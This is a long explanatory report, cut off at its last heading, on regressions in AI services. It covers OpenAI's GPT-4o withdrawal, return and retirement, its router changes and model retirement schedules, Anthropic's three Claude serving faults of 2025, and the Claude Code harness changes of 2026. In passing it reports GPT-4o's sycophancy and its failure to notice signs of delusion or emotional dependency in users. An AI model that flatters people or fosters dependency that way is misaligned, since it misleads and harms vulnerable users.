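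Shortly before noon Pacific time on 8 August, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus users and watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. The same day he announced that OpenAI would double the GPT-5 limits for Plus users, adjust when the router switched to reasoning, and show more clearly which model was answering. At first, subscribers had to turn on a setting for older models to see GPT-4o. On 12 August, as VentureBeat reported, OpenAI put it in the model picker by default on every paid plan (Plus, Pro, Team, Enterprise and Edu). A second setting brought back o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. Only Pro users got GPT-4.5, which Altman said "costs a lot of GPUs".

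OpenAI was probably able to act this quickly because it had never switched GPT-4o off. On 8 August the GPT-5 rollout was behind schedule, so some accounts were still using the old models, which the API was also serving. OpenAI therefore mainly had to restore GPT-4o to the menu and provide enough capacity for the people who would select it. In April, by contrast, it had needed about 24 hours to move all of ChatGPT's traffic from one version to another.

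### A partial reversal

GPT-5 remained the default after 12 August. Subscribers could select GPT-4o instead, but free users could not. For free users, OpenAI fixed forward, repairing GPT-5 while they used it.

OpenAI's first repair was to let users bypass GPT-5's router. From 12 August, they could select Fast or Thinking mode themselves, or leave the choice to the router by using Auto, which OpenAI expected most people to do. OpenAI also raised the GPT-5 Thinking limit for Plus subscribers to 3,000 messages a week, after which they could continue with a smaller reasoning model.

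On 15 August OpenAI changed GPT-5's default personality, which users had found "too reserved and professional". The updated model would make small acknowledgements such as "Good question" or "Great start". The change was delicate because users were asking for a friendlier model, and user approval had helped cause the sycophancy episode less than four months earlier. OpenAI said that its internal evaluations showed no increase in sycophancy over GPT-5's earlier personality. It published no scores, but it had tested this update for sycophancy, which it had not done in April.

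At the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI also announced that it would retire Standard Voice Mode, the older way of speaking with ChatGPT, after 30 days. On 9 September, when the feature was still available, OpenAI said it would keep it while it addressed users' complaints about its replacement.

When OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, it also restored the model's known faults. A few days before the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had acknowledged, in a post that Willison quotes, that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". OpenAI had good reason to expect GPT-5 to be safer in this respect. The people most eager to have GPT-4o back may have included some of those most affected by these faults, though nobody has published data on who selected it.

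### OpenAI removes the router for free users

On 11 December 2025, when it released GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the router from the free plan after 126 days and also stopped switching models automatically for subscribers to its cheaper Go plan. Messages from both groups then went to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, unless users selected Thinking from a menu.

OpenAI said it made the change "to maximize choice", which is hard to accept as a full explanation. It wrote that free users could "still" choose reasoning, which implies that they already could, and if so, the change removed the automatic option without adding another. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* described the change as a way to save money, assuming that many free users would never check which model they were using. This motive is plausible, since a reasoning model computes for longer before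 it answers, but OpenAI had not replied to Gizmodo's questions when the article appeared. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* objected to the removal because people have learned to treat a fast answer as a good one, and argued that OpenAI should have taught them that the opposite is often true with AI.

Gizmodo also raised concerns about users in distress, but in October OpenAI had already begun sending many of their messages to GPT-5 Instant, which it said handled them as well as GPT-5 Thinking. The December change hurt free users more on difficult everyday questions, such as long calculations, which the router would have sent to the reasoning model automatically. OpenAI did not publish how often the router had done this, so nobody outside the company can estimate how many answers became worse.

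Paying users kept automatic switching, but in March 2026 OpenAI moved it to a configuration menu as a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking". Free users lost automatic switching, so they again had to decide when a question needed a reasoning model, as they had before August 2025. This was only a partial rollback, because the models they chose between were new.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for six months after its return. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, together with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. It said it had restored GPT-4o because some Plus and Pro users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred its warmth and conversational style. It had since worked on these areas in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm.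 It also said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

This percentage probably understates GPT-4o's popularity among the people who could use it. OpenAI gave a share of "users" and did not indicate that it had excluded those on the free plan, who could not select the model. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of paying users. Few people change a default, so daily use is also a poor measure of how many would have preferred the older model in a direct comparison.

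In August Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o. The company gave 15 days' notice, less than it gave for several other models.

| Model | OpenAI announced removal | Removal from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | 7 August 2025 | From 7 August 2025, account by account | None |
| GPT-5 Instant and Thinking | 12 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 3 months |
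| GPT-4o, second removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | November 2026 | 23 December 2026 (planned) | About 30 days |

Organisations could use GPT-4o for longer. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers had access to it until 3 April 2026 inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up with its own instructions and files. OpenAI then moved these to newer models automatically, so a custom GPT with instructions written for GPT-4o could start to behave differently even if nobody had edited it.

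GPT-4o remained available through the API, but the version used in ChatGPT did not, because OpenAI removed the `chatgpt-4o-latest` alias that same month.

### Retiring models two generations back

By 2026 OpenAI included a transition period in most of its launches. When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May, paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Enterprise and Edu customers could switch on selected older models for a limited time. In November OpenAI said that it usually retires models that are two generations behind, to free computing capacity so that more people can use its newer ones, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布 GPT-6.2 Sol 登陆 ChatGPT*.

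GPT-6.2 Sol began to reach paying users of ChatGPT's chat page on 23 November. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 Sol on 23 December from the chat page and from Work and Codex, its products for office tasks and programming. Users again objected to losing a model. Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026) counted hundreds of posts asking OpenAI to keep it. Some users said that GPT-6 condensed texts too heavily and lost nuances, and others said that GPT-5.6 Sol was more reliable for cybersecurity work. Blake (2026), in *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's supporters considered the replacement inferior. The model had been in ChatGPT for less than five months when OpenAI announced its removal.

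The compute argument for retiring a model is strongest when few people use it. Suppose a service runs 1,000 copies of its default model, and an older model of the same size attracts 0.1 per cent of the traffic. On average, one copy could carry that load, but the developer needs several to cover peak hours, breakdowns and distant regions. If it keeps ten, the old model takes up about 1 per cent of the machines, and each request to it costs roughly ten times as much to serve as one to the default model. Retiring it frees about nine copies, because its users' requests still need about one copy's worth of capacity elsewhere. The saving is small for a single model but adds up for a company that releases a new one every few weeks. A popular old model's copies are already well used, so retiring it frees much capacity only if the replacement is cheaper to run.

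eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* notes that each additional model needs customer support, evaluation and safety monitoring, which add to the expense of machines. This work does not shrink in proportion to the number of users, because even a model used by 0.1 per cent of people can give dangerous advice that the developer has to watch for.

Retirement also makes a later rollback harder. While the previous model is still in service, the developer only has to add capacity and send traffic back to it. After retiring the model, the developer first has to reload the weights and test them with everything it has changed since. Users can no longer switch back themselves or run the same question through both models to show that the new one is worse.

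If OpenAI removes only models two generations back, the immediate predecessor, which developers most often need, stays available. How much protection this gives depends on how often OpenAI releases models. GPT-6 Sol reached the chat page on 7 October 2026, so subscribers will have had it alongside GPT-5.6 Sol for 77 days when the older model is removed. That is ample time to notice a fault like April's, which OpenAI recognised in three days. It might be too short for a fault that appears only over months of conversation. It might also be too short for one that OpenAI introduced in GPT-5.6 Sol's successor and carried over into the next model, because the remaining predecessor would have the same fault.

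### Whether OpenAI should have brought GPT-4o back

One argument against bringing GPT-4o back is that the complaints may not have represented most users. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users complained, OpenAI would receive 70,000 complaints, enough to dominate an online forum, but would learn nothing about what everyone else thought. People who post are also more likely to use the product heavily or feel strongly about it. Another argument is that what users liked about GPT-4o overlapped with what was wrong with it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes a model known for its people-pleasing style, to which some people had become attached. OpenAI had already released one bad update because it trusted users' approval over its testers' doubts.

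Losing a model still harms each person who relies on it just as much, however few they are. One Reddit user quoted by Willison relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and other long interactions, and found GPT-5 different enough to interfere with their work. Willison also summarises an argument by Casey Fiesler, a professor, who agreed that ChatGPT should be more careful when people ask it for advice about their lives, but thought the sudden change could be a painful loss for someone who already relied on it. Hron (2025), in *Don't Mistake Advancements for Improvement*, made the case for professional users, whose familiar workflows broke when OpenAI withdrew models without warning. He is chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers and tax advisers, so he has an interest in presenting stability as something customers should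 pay for. His remedy was quite unlike OpenAI's, because he wanted the supplier to test and choose the model so that customers would never need a model picker.

Most of these objections are about how suddenly OpenAI removed GPT-4o. OpenAI could have avoided much of the trouble in August by keeping the model in the picker for three months, as it did with GPT-5 in November. The router's brief failure would also have mattered less, because subscribers could have used another model. A notice period is less help to people who never wanted to give GPT-4o up. But a permanent right to the model would have forced OpenAI to keep offering it after admitting its weaknesses with vulnerable users. A gradual transition with support for those users seems better than either abrupt removal or indefinite access.

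The number of complaints also matters less when the developer can check whether they are true. On 7 August users said that GPT-5 was giving poor answers, and for part of that day they were right, because the router was broken. The claim that GPT-6 loses nuances when it condenses a text is just as testable. OpenAI could have both models summarize the same documents and ask readers to mark what is missing, without telling them which model wrote which summary. OpenAI has until 23 December to run this test while its subscribers can still repeat it themselves.

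## Claude's three serving faults of August and September 2025

In August and early September 2025, many users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers, although Anthropic had not changed the models' weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, attributes the decline to three separate faults in the serving stack. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. By late August they had become so frequent and persistent that Anthropic opened an investigation.

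Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's own apps and API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic aims for the same quality everywhere, but each kind of chip needs its own optimised software, so a fault can degrade answers on one without affecting the others. Two of the three faults occurred only on TPUs serving Anthropic's own platform.

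The dates also differed between models. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic's small, medium and large models.

| Fault | Model | Began (2025) | Ended (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Fix deployed 4 September, complete by 16 or 18 September depending on the platform |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 August | 28 August |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
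| Token selection | Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September |
| Token selection | Opus 3 (probable) | 25 or 26 August | 12 September |
| Token selection | Sonnet 4 (suspected) | 25 or 26 August | Date not published |

### Short requests on long-context servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a window of 1 million tokens and had configured separate servers for it. From 5 August its routing software sent some short requests to these servers, which answered them less well. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

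Anthropic did not explain why the long-context servers handled short requests badly. One possible reason is the method used to extend the context window. A model needs the position of each token, and some open-source serving software rescales these positions by a fixed factor so that long texts fit. The software applies the same factor to short texts, which can make the answers slightly worse.

On 29 August engineers changed the load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, twenty times the initial share. Complaints rose sharply on the 29th, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with such a routine change. The fault was much rarer on the other platforms, peaking at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock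 and staying below 0.0004 per cent on Vertex AI.

These averages conceal large differences between users, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests usually go to the server that answered the first one. Developers often design routing this way so that the server can reuse cached results from the conversation. Suppose that 1,000 people each send 50 requests and the router misdirects 400 of them, or 0.8 per cent. If the router chose a server afresh for every request, about 330 people would get at least one worse answer, and most of them would get only one or two. If it always kept each person on the same server, eight people would get 50 worse answers each and everyone else would get none. Anthropic's routing was somewhere between these extremes, so some users could truthfully report that Claude had become much worse while others saw no change.

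About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Even a small share of misrouted requests can affect this many people, because programmers send many requests. At a constant rate of 0.8 per cent, and without stickiness, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30 per cent chance that at least one is misrouted. The share of users affected therefore does not show how badly the fault affected each person, and Anthropic did not publish how many misrouted messages a typical user had.

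Anthropic corrected the routing logic and began deploying the fix on 4 September. It completed the rollout by 16 September on its own platform and Vertex AI, and by 18 September on Bedrock. The Bedrock date is a day after the postmortem was published, so Anthropic either gave a planned date or edited the text afterwards. *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on Anthropic's status page, had already reported on 9 September that the fault was resolved and had ended on 4 September. Both accounts can be roughly right if the first stage of the rollout removed most of the misrouting.

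Anthropic could have reduced the harm sooner by reverting the load-balancing change of 29 August. This should have brought the share of misrouted requests back to about 0.8 per cent, though it would not have fixed the routing. Anthropic does not mention reverting the change.

### Corrupted output

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. It included an optimisation meant to speed up the models, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer. A reply to an English question might contain a Thai greeting, and a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error.

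Even a very rare error of this kind can affect many answers, because each answer consists of many tokens. If one token in 10,000 were wrong, about 10 per cent of answers 1,000 tokens long would contain at least one wrong token. Readers can usually ignore a stray character in prose, but in a program it may prevent the code from running. Anthropic did not publish the real error rate or the share of requests that contained such errors.

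Anthropic told customers about a problem with the Opus models before it published the postmortem. In a status notice of 29 August, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), the company wrote that some Opus 4.1 answers had been worse from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August, with "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling in Claude Code". It blamed a rollout of its inference stack, or serving software, which it had since rolled back for Opus 4.1. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, calculated that the problem lasted 56.5 hours. He thought the notice remarkable because complaints that a model has become worse often turn out to be unfounded.

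Anthropic did not explicitly link this notice to any of the three faults, but the models and dates match those of the corrupted-output fault, and stray tokens would explain the malformed responses. In the postmortem, Anthropic gave 28 August as the end of that fault for both Opus models, but in its 29 August notice it wrote that it was still rolling back Opus 4. The postmortem's date may therefore be correct only for Opus 4.1.

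The 56.5-hour figure also covers only the model that recovered fastest. Sonnet 4, which Anthropic did not mention in the notice, produced corrupted output until 2 September, about eight days after the deployment. The company then added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

### How Claude selects a token

The remaining fault was in the sampling code, which usually picks each token at random, giving more probable tokens a better chance. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the code favours them, and at zero it should always pick the most probable token.

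A random choice among all tokens would occasionally produce nonsense, since thousands of unsuitable tokens each have a tiny probability. Top-p sampling excludes them. The code ranks the tokens, adds up their probabilities from the top until the sum reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999 at Anthropic, and discards the rest. If five tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.025, 0.01 and 0.005, a threshold of 0.99 removes only the least probable one. If an error removed the most probable token instead, the code would choose among tokens that together should have been picked only a tenth of the time. It would pick the one with a probability of 0.06 about 60 per cent of the time.

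Ranking a whole vocabulary takes time, especially because Anthropic divides each large model among tens of chips and has to move data between them. A top-k operation saves work by finding only the *k* most probable tokens, and Anthropic used an approximate version that is faster still. *TPU-KNN* (Chern, Hechtman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the algorithm for searching databases on Google's chips. The algorithm divides the values into bins and keeps only the largest in each, so if two of the *k* largest values share a bin, it loses the smaller one.

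This happens less often when there are more bins. By Chern and colleagues' formula, finding 95 per cent of the 100 largest values on average requires about 1,930 bins. JAX, the programming library that offers the operation, uses 95 per cent as its default target. Whatever the target, the largest value is always found, because it is also the largest in its bin. A correct approximation may therefore omit an improbable token, which hardly matters, but never the most probable one.

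A mismatch in numerical precision caused a separate problem. Anthropic's models compute token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that holds only two or three significant digits. The part of a TPU that processes these numbers works natively in 32 bits. By default, XLA, the Google compiler that translates programs into instructions for the chip, can therefore run some steps in 32 bits to save time. Different steps of the same calculation can then produce different answers for which token is most probable.

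For example, probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4004 both become 0.4004 in bf16. Suppose one step works in 32 bits and finds a maximum of 0.4012. If the next step searches the 16-bit values for one at least that high, it finds none, and the best token is lost. This simplifies whatever Anthropic's code did, but a mismatch of this general kind sometimes removed the top token. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case at Google. A program rounded numbers to 16 bits and subtracted the results from the originals to measure the rounding error. The compiler skipped the rounding, so the measured error was always zero.

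### The workaround and the compiler bug

Anthropic first noticed in December 2024 that its TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero, and engineers added a workaround for that case. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the mismatch in precision. The mismatch was the expected effect of the compiler's default setting, though they had taken it for a compiler bug. They rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch and to handle probabilities near the top-p threshold better. They also removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause.

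But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, XLA compiled the approximate top-k operation incorrectly, and the operation returned completely wrong results. Once the workaround was gone, these errors reached users.

In the postmortem, Anthropic gives two dates for the deployment of the new code, 25 August in its summary of the fault and 26 August in the more detailed account. The later date is more likely, because Anthropic also wrote that two of the faults came from deployments "on August 25 and 26", and the corrupted-output fault came from the one on the 25th. Anthropic's status notice of 9 September also dates the start of the token-selection fault to 26 August.

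The bug was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, probably partly because the bug depended on batch size. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the compiler may produce different instructions for different batch sizes, so whether a prompt triggered the bug could depend on how many other requests the server was handling.

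Cano and colleagues, who work on XLA at Google, found another top-k bug that shows how such an error can arise. For small batches, the compiler spread a list of values over 128 parallel lanes to sort it faster, but then miscalculated the values' original positions. In a list of 1,024 values, it would report the value at position 261 as coming from position 42. If the values were token probabilities, the position would identify the token, so the program would output an unrelated one. The bug in Claude affected a different operation, and neither Anthropic nor Google has said that the two bugs were the same.

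The fault also came and went depending on which operations ran before or after the top-k step and whether debugging tools were on. XLA merges many operations into one block of code to avoid moving data in and out of the chip's main memory. Cano and colleagues explain that looking for a compiler bug can make it disappear, because an engineer usually has to split the block to see an intermediate result, and the compiler then translates the pieces differently.

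Roune, who led software development for an earlier generation of TPUs at Google, argues in *Testing and Benchmarking of AI Compilers* that approximate top-k was a new operation and had not been tested enough. It was not very new, since Chern and colleagues had made it available in 2022, and more testing might still have missed the bug. According to Cano and colleagues, each pass through XLA's test suite includes well over a million test runs, yet wrong translations still escape because there are far too many possible combinations of operations, sizes and settings. Their newer methods, which include comparing results across the code that Google's own services run, have led to fixes for more than 142 compiler bugs. *Ekka* (2026) documents 90 cases of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving systems.

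### Reverting the code and repairing it

Anthropic first observed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new sampling code for that model on 4 September. The rollback restored the December workaround, which hid the compiler bug again, and the precision mismatch that the new code was meant to remove. Users got better answers from the old version even though it contained both defects.

A rollback was therefore a good way to help users quickly, but it was not enough as a permanent fix. The workaround had protected against the compiler bug only by accident, so the next engineer to tidy up the sampling code could have removed it again and exposed the same bug.

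Anthropic repaired the code by replacing approximate top-k with an exact version, which does not use the faulty operation. It had chosen the approximation because the exact operation was much too slow, but found during the investigation that this was no longer the case. It also moved some additional steps to 32-bit precision to make them consistent. Anthropic accepted the small loss of efficiency that resulted.

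This repair did not restore Claude's exact behaviour from before August. Anthropic warned that the exact operation might include slightly different tokens near the top-p threshold, and that a few customers might benefit from adjusting their top-p settings. Google also had to make a third change, to fix the compiler bug. Anthropic gave Google's engineers a short program that returned correct results on an ordinary processor but wrong ones on a TPU, and was still working with them on a fix when it published the postmortem. Claude no longer needed that fix, but anyone else who used the approximate operation on a TPU might still need it.

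Anthropic could have made the fault easier to undo by deploying the new sampling code first and removing the workaround a few days later. Errors would then have appeared only after the removal, so engineers would have known to suspect it and could have restored the workaround while keeping the new code's improvements.

### Rolling back one model at a time

Anthropic's TPU software served several models, and the company rolled each one back separately as evidence accumulated, whereas OpenAI's reversal of GPT-4o in April involved only one model. After Anthropic restored the old sampling code for Haiku 3.5, it noticed complaints about Opus 3 that resembled the same fault. It rolled back Opus 3 on 12 September, eight days after Haiku 3.5. Anthropic also removed the configuration that caused corrupted output at different times for different models, and Sonnet 4 kept it for about five days longer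 than Opus 4.1.

There are reasons to proceed this way. The compiler bug appeared only with some model configurations, so a fault in Haiku 3.5 did not prove that the other models had it. Every rollback also takes work and may undo improvements. On 28 August Anthropic may not yet have known which part of the new inference stack had corrupted the Opus models' output, so it may have had less reason to suspect Sonnet 4.

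Still, the delay harmed people who used the models that Anthropic reverted last. On 9 September, Anthropic told customers that the token-selection fault affected some Sonnet 4 requests. An extensive investigation could not reproduce the fault on that model, but Anthropic eventually rolled back the sampling code as a precaution. If the earlier version is available and has no serious disadvantage, it seems better to revert every model that shares the faulty code as soon as one shows the fault, and to investigate the others afterwards.

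Sonnet 4 also shows why complaints are an unreliable test of whether a rollback has worked. In the last days of August it was affected by misrouting, corrupted output and possibly the token-selection fault. On 2 September Anthropic rolled back the configuration that was corrupting output. This removed that source of stray Thai characters, but many requests were still going to the wrong servers. A complaint on 3 September was therefore not evidence that the rollback had failed, and Anthropic had to test for each fault separately.

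### Whether Anthropic had lowered quality on purpose

During the decline, some users suspected Anthropic of deliberately serving a cheaper, weaker version of Claude. Anthropic denied this in the postmortem: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's servers, but they can judge how well the explanation fits the evidence. The account of the compiler bug is specific, and Google's engineers received a program that demonstrated the bug. Cano and colleagues cite the postmortem as an example of how compiler errors can harm live services, which they would be unlikely to do if their own team disputed it.

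Efforts to save computing time did contribute to the faults, though. An optimisation for speed corrupted the output of the Opus models and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic had used approximate top-k because it was faster. In its notice of 29 August, the company acknowledged that it often changes its software to serve models more efficiently, while intending to keep the quality the same. Users had correctly noticed that the answers were worse, but if Anthropic's account is accurate, they were wrong about its intention. Willison (2025) welcomed the detail in the postmortem but thought that Anthropic's reputation for serving its models reliably had "taken a notable hit".

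### The changes Anthropic promised

Anthropic's existing checks, which included benchmarks, spot checks by engineers and canary releases, had not exposed the faults. In the postmortem it announced three further changes:

- It had developed more sensitive evaluations that can distinguish a working implementation of a model from a broken one, and would continue to improve them.
- It would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, to catch errors such as the misrouting.
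- It would build better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy. Its internal rules limit when engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, and this had made the faults harder to reproduce.

The second change addresses a gap in testing, because an evaluation that sends its questions directly to a correctly configured server cannot detect a router that sends users' requests to the wrong one. Anthropic also asked users to keep reporting bad answers through a command in Claude Code or the thumbs-down button, because specific examples had helped it isolate the faults.

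InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes two reactions. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind asked whether the flexibility of using three kinds of chip was worth the slower development and the effect on customers. Anthropic says it needs all three for capacity and regional coverage. Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check one small piece of software after every change. He also objected to Anthropic's plan to rely even more on evaluations of whole models.

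Hearn is right that a direct test would be much more sensitive. Comparing the top-k operation's output with a correct list reveals a single wrong token, whereas a model may recover from that token and still answer the evaluation question correctly. But testing the operation on its own could have missed this bug, which depended on the batch size and the surrounding operations. A reliable test would have to run the live service's compiled code at the batch sizes that occur there. Anthropic's new check for unexpected characters is a step in this direction, though it would not detect a wrong English word.

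## Claude Code's declining answers in March and April 2026

Between 4 March and 16 April 2026, Anthropic released three changes that made Claude Code worse. All three were in the harness, which prepares each request before a model receives it, whereas the serving faults of 2025 were in the software that runs the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem of 23 April 2026, describes the three changes. They also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and Cowork, a product that runs on it.

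Anthropic said that the API was unaffected. The API carried out Claude Code's requests correctly, but those requests specified less thinking, left out part of the conversation or contained an unhelpful instruction. People who ran Claude Code with an API key therefore saw a change, while companies that called Claude from their own software, without the harness, did not.

| Change | Models | Began (2026) | Ended (2026) | How Anthropic ended it |
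|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 4 March | 7 April, but later for Pro and Max subscribers | Restored the setting |
| Reasoning lost after an idle hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 26 March | 10 April | Repaired the code |
| Length limit in the system prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 20 April | Removed the instruction |

### The lower default effort

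Each request from Claude Code includes an effort level that guides how much the model thinks before it answers. According to Amazon Web Services documentation, Claude always thinks at high effort, while at medium effort it thinks moderately and may skip thinking for very simple queries.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default effort level to high. Some users then complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and used a disproportionate number of tokens. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks in much less time, so the company made it the default on 4 March. In the release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, Anthropic called medium "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness".

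Claude's success rate can fall slightly on average but sharply on difficult tasks. Suppose that nine tasks in ten are easy and that Claude solves 98 per cent of them at either high or medium effort. It solves 60 per cent of the hard ones at high effort and 40 per cent at medium. Switching from high to medium effort then lowers the overall success rate only from 94.2 to 92.2 per cent, but a programmer who brings Claude mostly hard problems sees it fail about 50 per cent more often.

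Anthropic explained the new default in a dialog. According to the release notes, it also brought back "ultrathink", a keyword that requests high effort for a single turn, when it lowered the default on 4 March. After users began to report that Claude Code felt less intelligent, Anthropic added notices at start-up and a selector for the effort level, but most users stayed on medium effort.

Anthropic doesn't explain why, but in the notices it recommended medium effort and asked users to choose before they had seen any harm. When a bad answer came days later, users would have had to repeat the task at high effort to learn whether the setting was the cause. One programmer wrote on Hacker News that he had not known about the new default until the quality "nosedived", and that he lost about a day of work because of it.

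Anthropic says it restored high effort on 7 April, but many subscribers had to wait longer. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.94* shows that the release of that day restored it for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who paid through an API key or a cloud platform. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* lists the same correction for individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans, who got it in version 2.1.117. According to the postmortem, the previous release had already resolved all three faults. For a Max subscriber who stayed on Opus 4.6, the lower default therefore lasted at least 47 days, rather than the 34 implied by Anthropic's date.

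Subscribers who switched to Opus 4.7 when it came out on 16 April did not have to wait. Anthropic set that model's default effort level to "xhigh", a new level above high, for everyone who had not chosen a level themselves, according to its *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*.

### Reasoning lost after an idle hour

The second change was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper. At each step, Claude Code sends Claude the conversation so far, including the user's messages, Claude's reasoning, its tool calls (such as reading a file or running a test) and their results. Anthropic caches the processed conversation, and Claude Code's changelog indicates that the cache lasts an hour for subscribers.

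Claude therefore has to process the whole conversation again when a user returns after more than an hour. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token session, where a single message on resumption would use up a significant part of a subscriber's allowance. Anthropic decided to remove Claude's older reasoning from idle sessions just once, when the user resumed them and the cache had already expired. Claude Code would then go back to sending the full reasoning history.

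The version Anthropic released on 26 March removed older reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. Suppose a programmer asks Claude to fix a failing login test. Claude finds that two files store dates differently, and reasons that it must leave the second alone because a billing program reads it. It edits the first file, and the programmer goes to lunch for 70 minutes.

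When she returns, she asks for a related repair, and Claude Code removes the older reasoning, as Anthropic intended. Claude rereads the billing program and again works out why the second file must not change. A correct version of Claude Code would have kept this new reasoning, but the faulty version drops it as soon as a newer block replaces it. The conversation still shows that Claude read three files and edited one, but not why it left the second file alone. Claude may now read the billing program a third time, or mistakenly "correct" the second file and break the billing. Users reported this kind of forgetfulness and repetition, along with odd tool choices.

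The loss could also occur mid-task. If the programmer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude Code treated the message as the start of a new turn and removed even the reasoning behind the current step.

The bug probably also explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. When Claude Code removed a block of reasoning, the conversation no longer matched the cache from that point on, so the model had to process the rest again. Suppose a conversation has 200,000 tokens, a new request adds 2,000, and a cached token counts a tenth as much towards the limit as a fresh one. With an intact cache, the request counts as 22,000 fresh tokens. If Claude Code has removed a block 50,000 tokens before the end, the request counts as 67,000, about three times as many.

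Anthropic called the bug a corner case because it required a session that had been idle for an hour. Some people routinely returned to such sessions. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he wrote more prompts in them than in new ones.

### How the bug passed review

The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's staff. A test that starts a new session and finishes within minutes would never trigger the bug. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One tested message queuing and ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which accidentally suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested builds meant for the public. Anthropic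 did not say how many customers the bug affected, but if the display change also suppressed it on their computers, the number was lower than Willison's habits would suggest.

The company took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. During the investigation, it also ran its automated Code Review tool on the code changes that had introduced the bug, to see whether the tool could have caught it. With access to all the relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

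This evidence is encouraging but thin. It concerns a single bug, and Anthropic did not report how often it repeated the test or how many false alarms each model raised. A reviewer that flags many problems in every change will sometimes catch a real bug, but engineers will soon ignore it. The wider access may have mattered as much as the newer model, because the bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code, the API and the reasoning feature, and a reviewer that saw only one of them would have been unlikely to notice it. Anthropic said it was adding support for more repositories to the tool.

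### A length limit in the system prompt

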